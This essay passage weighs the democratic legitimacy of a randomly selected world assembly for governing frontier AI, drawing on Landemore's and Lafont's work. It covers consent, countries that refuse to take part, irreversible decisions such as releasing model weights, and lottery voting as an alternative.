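An Irish assembly gets its authority from the elected parliament that sets it up and, on constitutional questions, from the voters, who have the last word. A world assembly would have neither source of authority. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene the final assembly in her plan and guarantee that a process started by AI companies doesn't end up belonging to them. The UN could give the assembly official standing, but its own authority comes from governments, many of which were not freely elected.

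National votes could partly replace a world electorate. But if all 193 UN member states had to approve a rule, and each independently had a 90% chance of approving it, the chance of unanimous approval would be about 1 in 680 million. Approval by the United States and China alone would be enough to restrain most frontier developers, but it would leave out more than three-quarters of the world's adults.

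Lafont thinks justice requires fair rules for our dealings with everyone we can't avoid affecting, while democracy requires that the people who must obey a rule have a say in making it. A model released in California can affect people in Kenya, so Kenyans have a claim to fair rules about it. A rule for Californian companies would bind Americans, so Americans need a say in it too. This distinction favours letting a world assembly propose rules and asking each country to approve those that would bind its people. Kenyans would still depend on American approval, but they would at least have a public proposal to cite.

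Lafont thinks mini-publics could do the most for democracy in decisions that cross borders. Their main job would be to warn people about choices that hardly anyone is discussing, such as the terms of a trade agreement or the use of gene editing. Frontier AI involves secretive international bargaining and unpredictable technology, so an advisory world assembly fits her theory well.

In her book with Urbinati, she is much warier of a unified global order in which problem-solving assemblies replace electoral competition. Autocrats might readily agree to such an order because a randomly selected assembly can't vote them out. That would make agreement with authoritarian governments easier to reach, but it would also let those governments look democratic without holding elections.

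*'Representing and Being Represented in Turn'*, by Mansbridge, Cohen and colleagues, describes Landemore's broader aim as replacing citizen consent with citizen power. But hardly anyone would ever serve in a world assembly, so its members' power can't make up for everyone else's missing consent.

### Irreversible decisions and countries that refuse

People often accept a defeat because they can try again. Lafont defends constitutional courts partly because they give the losing side reasons that it can challenge later. But if an assembly allowed a company to publish a dangerous model's weights, the losing side could not try again.

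People who were never consulted can still change the policy after a temporary pause, so an assembly seems to need less authority to delay an irreversible step than to approve one. But delaying medical treatments can have irreversible effects too, and a pause that governments keep renewing is hardly temporary. Setting a fixed end date and requiring a new vote for any extension would help.

The result is harder to justify to countries that refuse to take part, because they haven't agreed to the procedure. The assembly could still argue that others have a right to protect themselves. If a laboratory in one country might cause a disaster in every other, that country's government can't reasonably insist that the risk is a private matter. But this argument justifies only measures against serious harm to outsiders, so it wouldn't entitle the assembly to decide how chatbots should talk to that country's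 schoolchildren.

A government's refusal to let its citizens join the draw also doesn't show what those citizens want. The refusal may give other countries grounds to restrict that government's laboratories, but the assembly shouldn't pretend to speak for the excluded citizens. Organisers could leave their seats visibly empty instead of filling them with people from neighbouring countries. The assembly would look less complete, but the organisers would be more honest about whose views were missing.

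### When chance is the reason

Lottery voting addresses the complaint about exclusion better than an assembly does. An engineer in Bangalore, for example, would cast a ballot with the same chance of deciding the result as anyone else's. People could accept the result without believing that a group of strangers knew better than they did.

Lottery voting does much worse at giving people reasons for the result. An assembly can publish its evidence and explain why 700 members wanted a pause. After a draw, officials can only say which ballot they picked. If 60% of voters wanted a pause and the draw went the other way, that majority would have to live with a result they opposed, and nobody could tell them why it was better. This is similar to Lafont's example of the voter who tosses a coin, except that here the whole population has to accept the toss.

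People could agree in advance to use lottery voting. Lafont doesn't think prior agreement is enough for self-government, because people could also agree to obey a dictator whom they may dismiss later. Her comparison is too harsh for a draw that settles one small, reversible question and leaves the rest to ordinary politics. The comparison is fairer when the draw settles something large and permanent, because people who later regretted the agreement could not undo the result.
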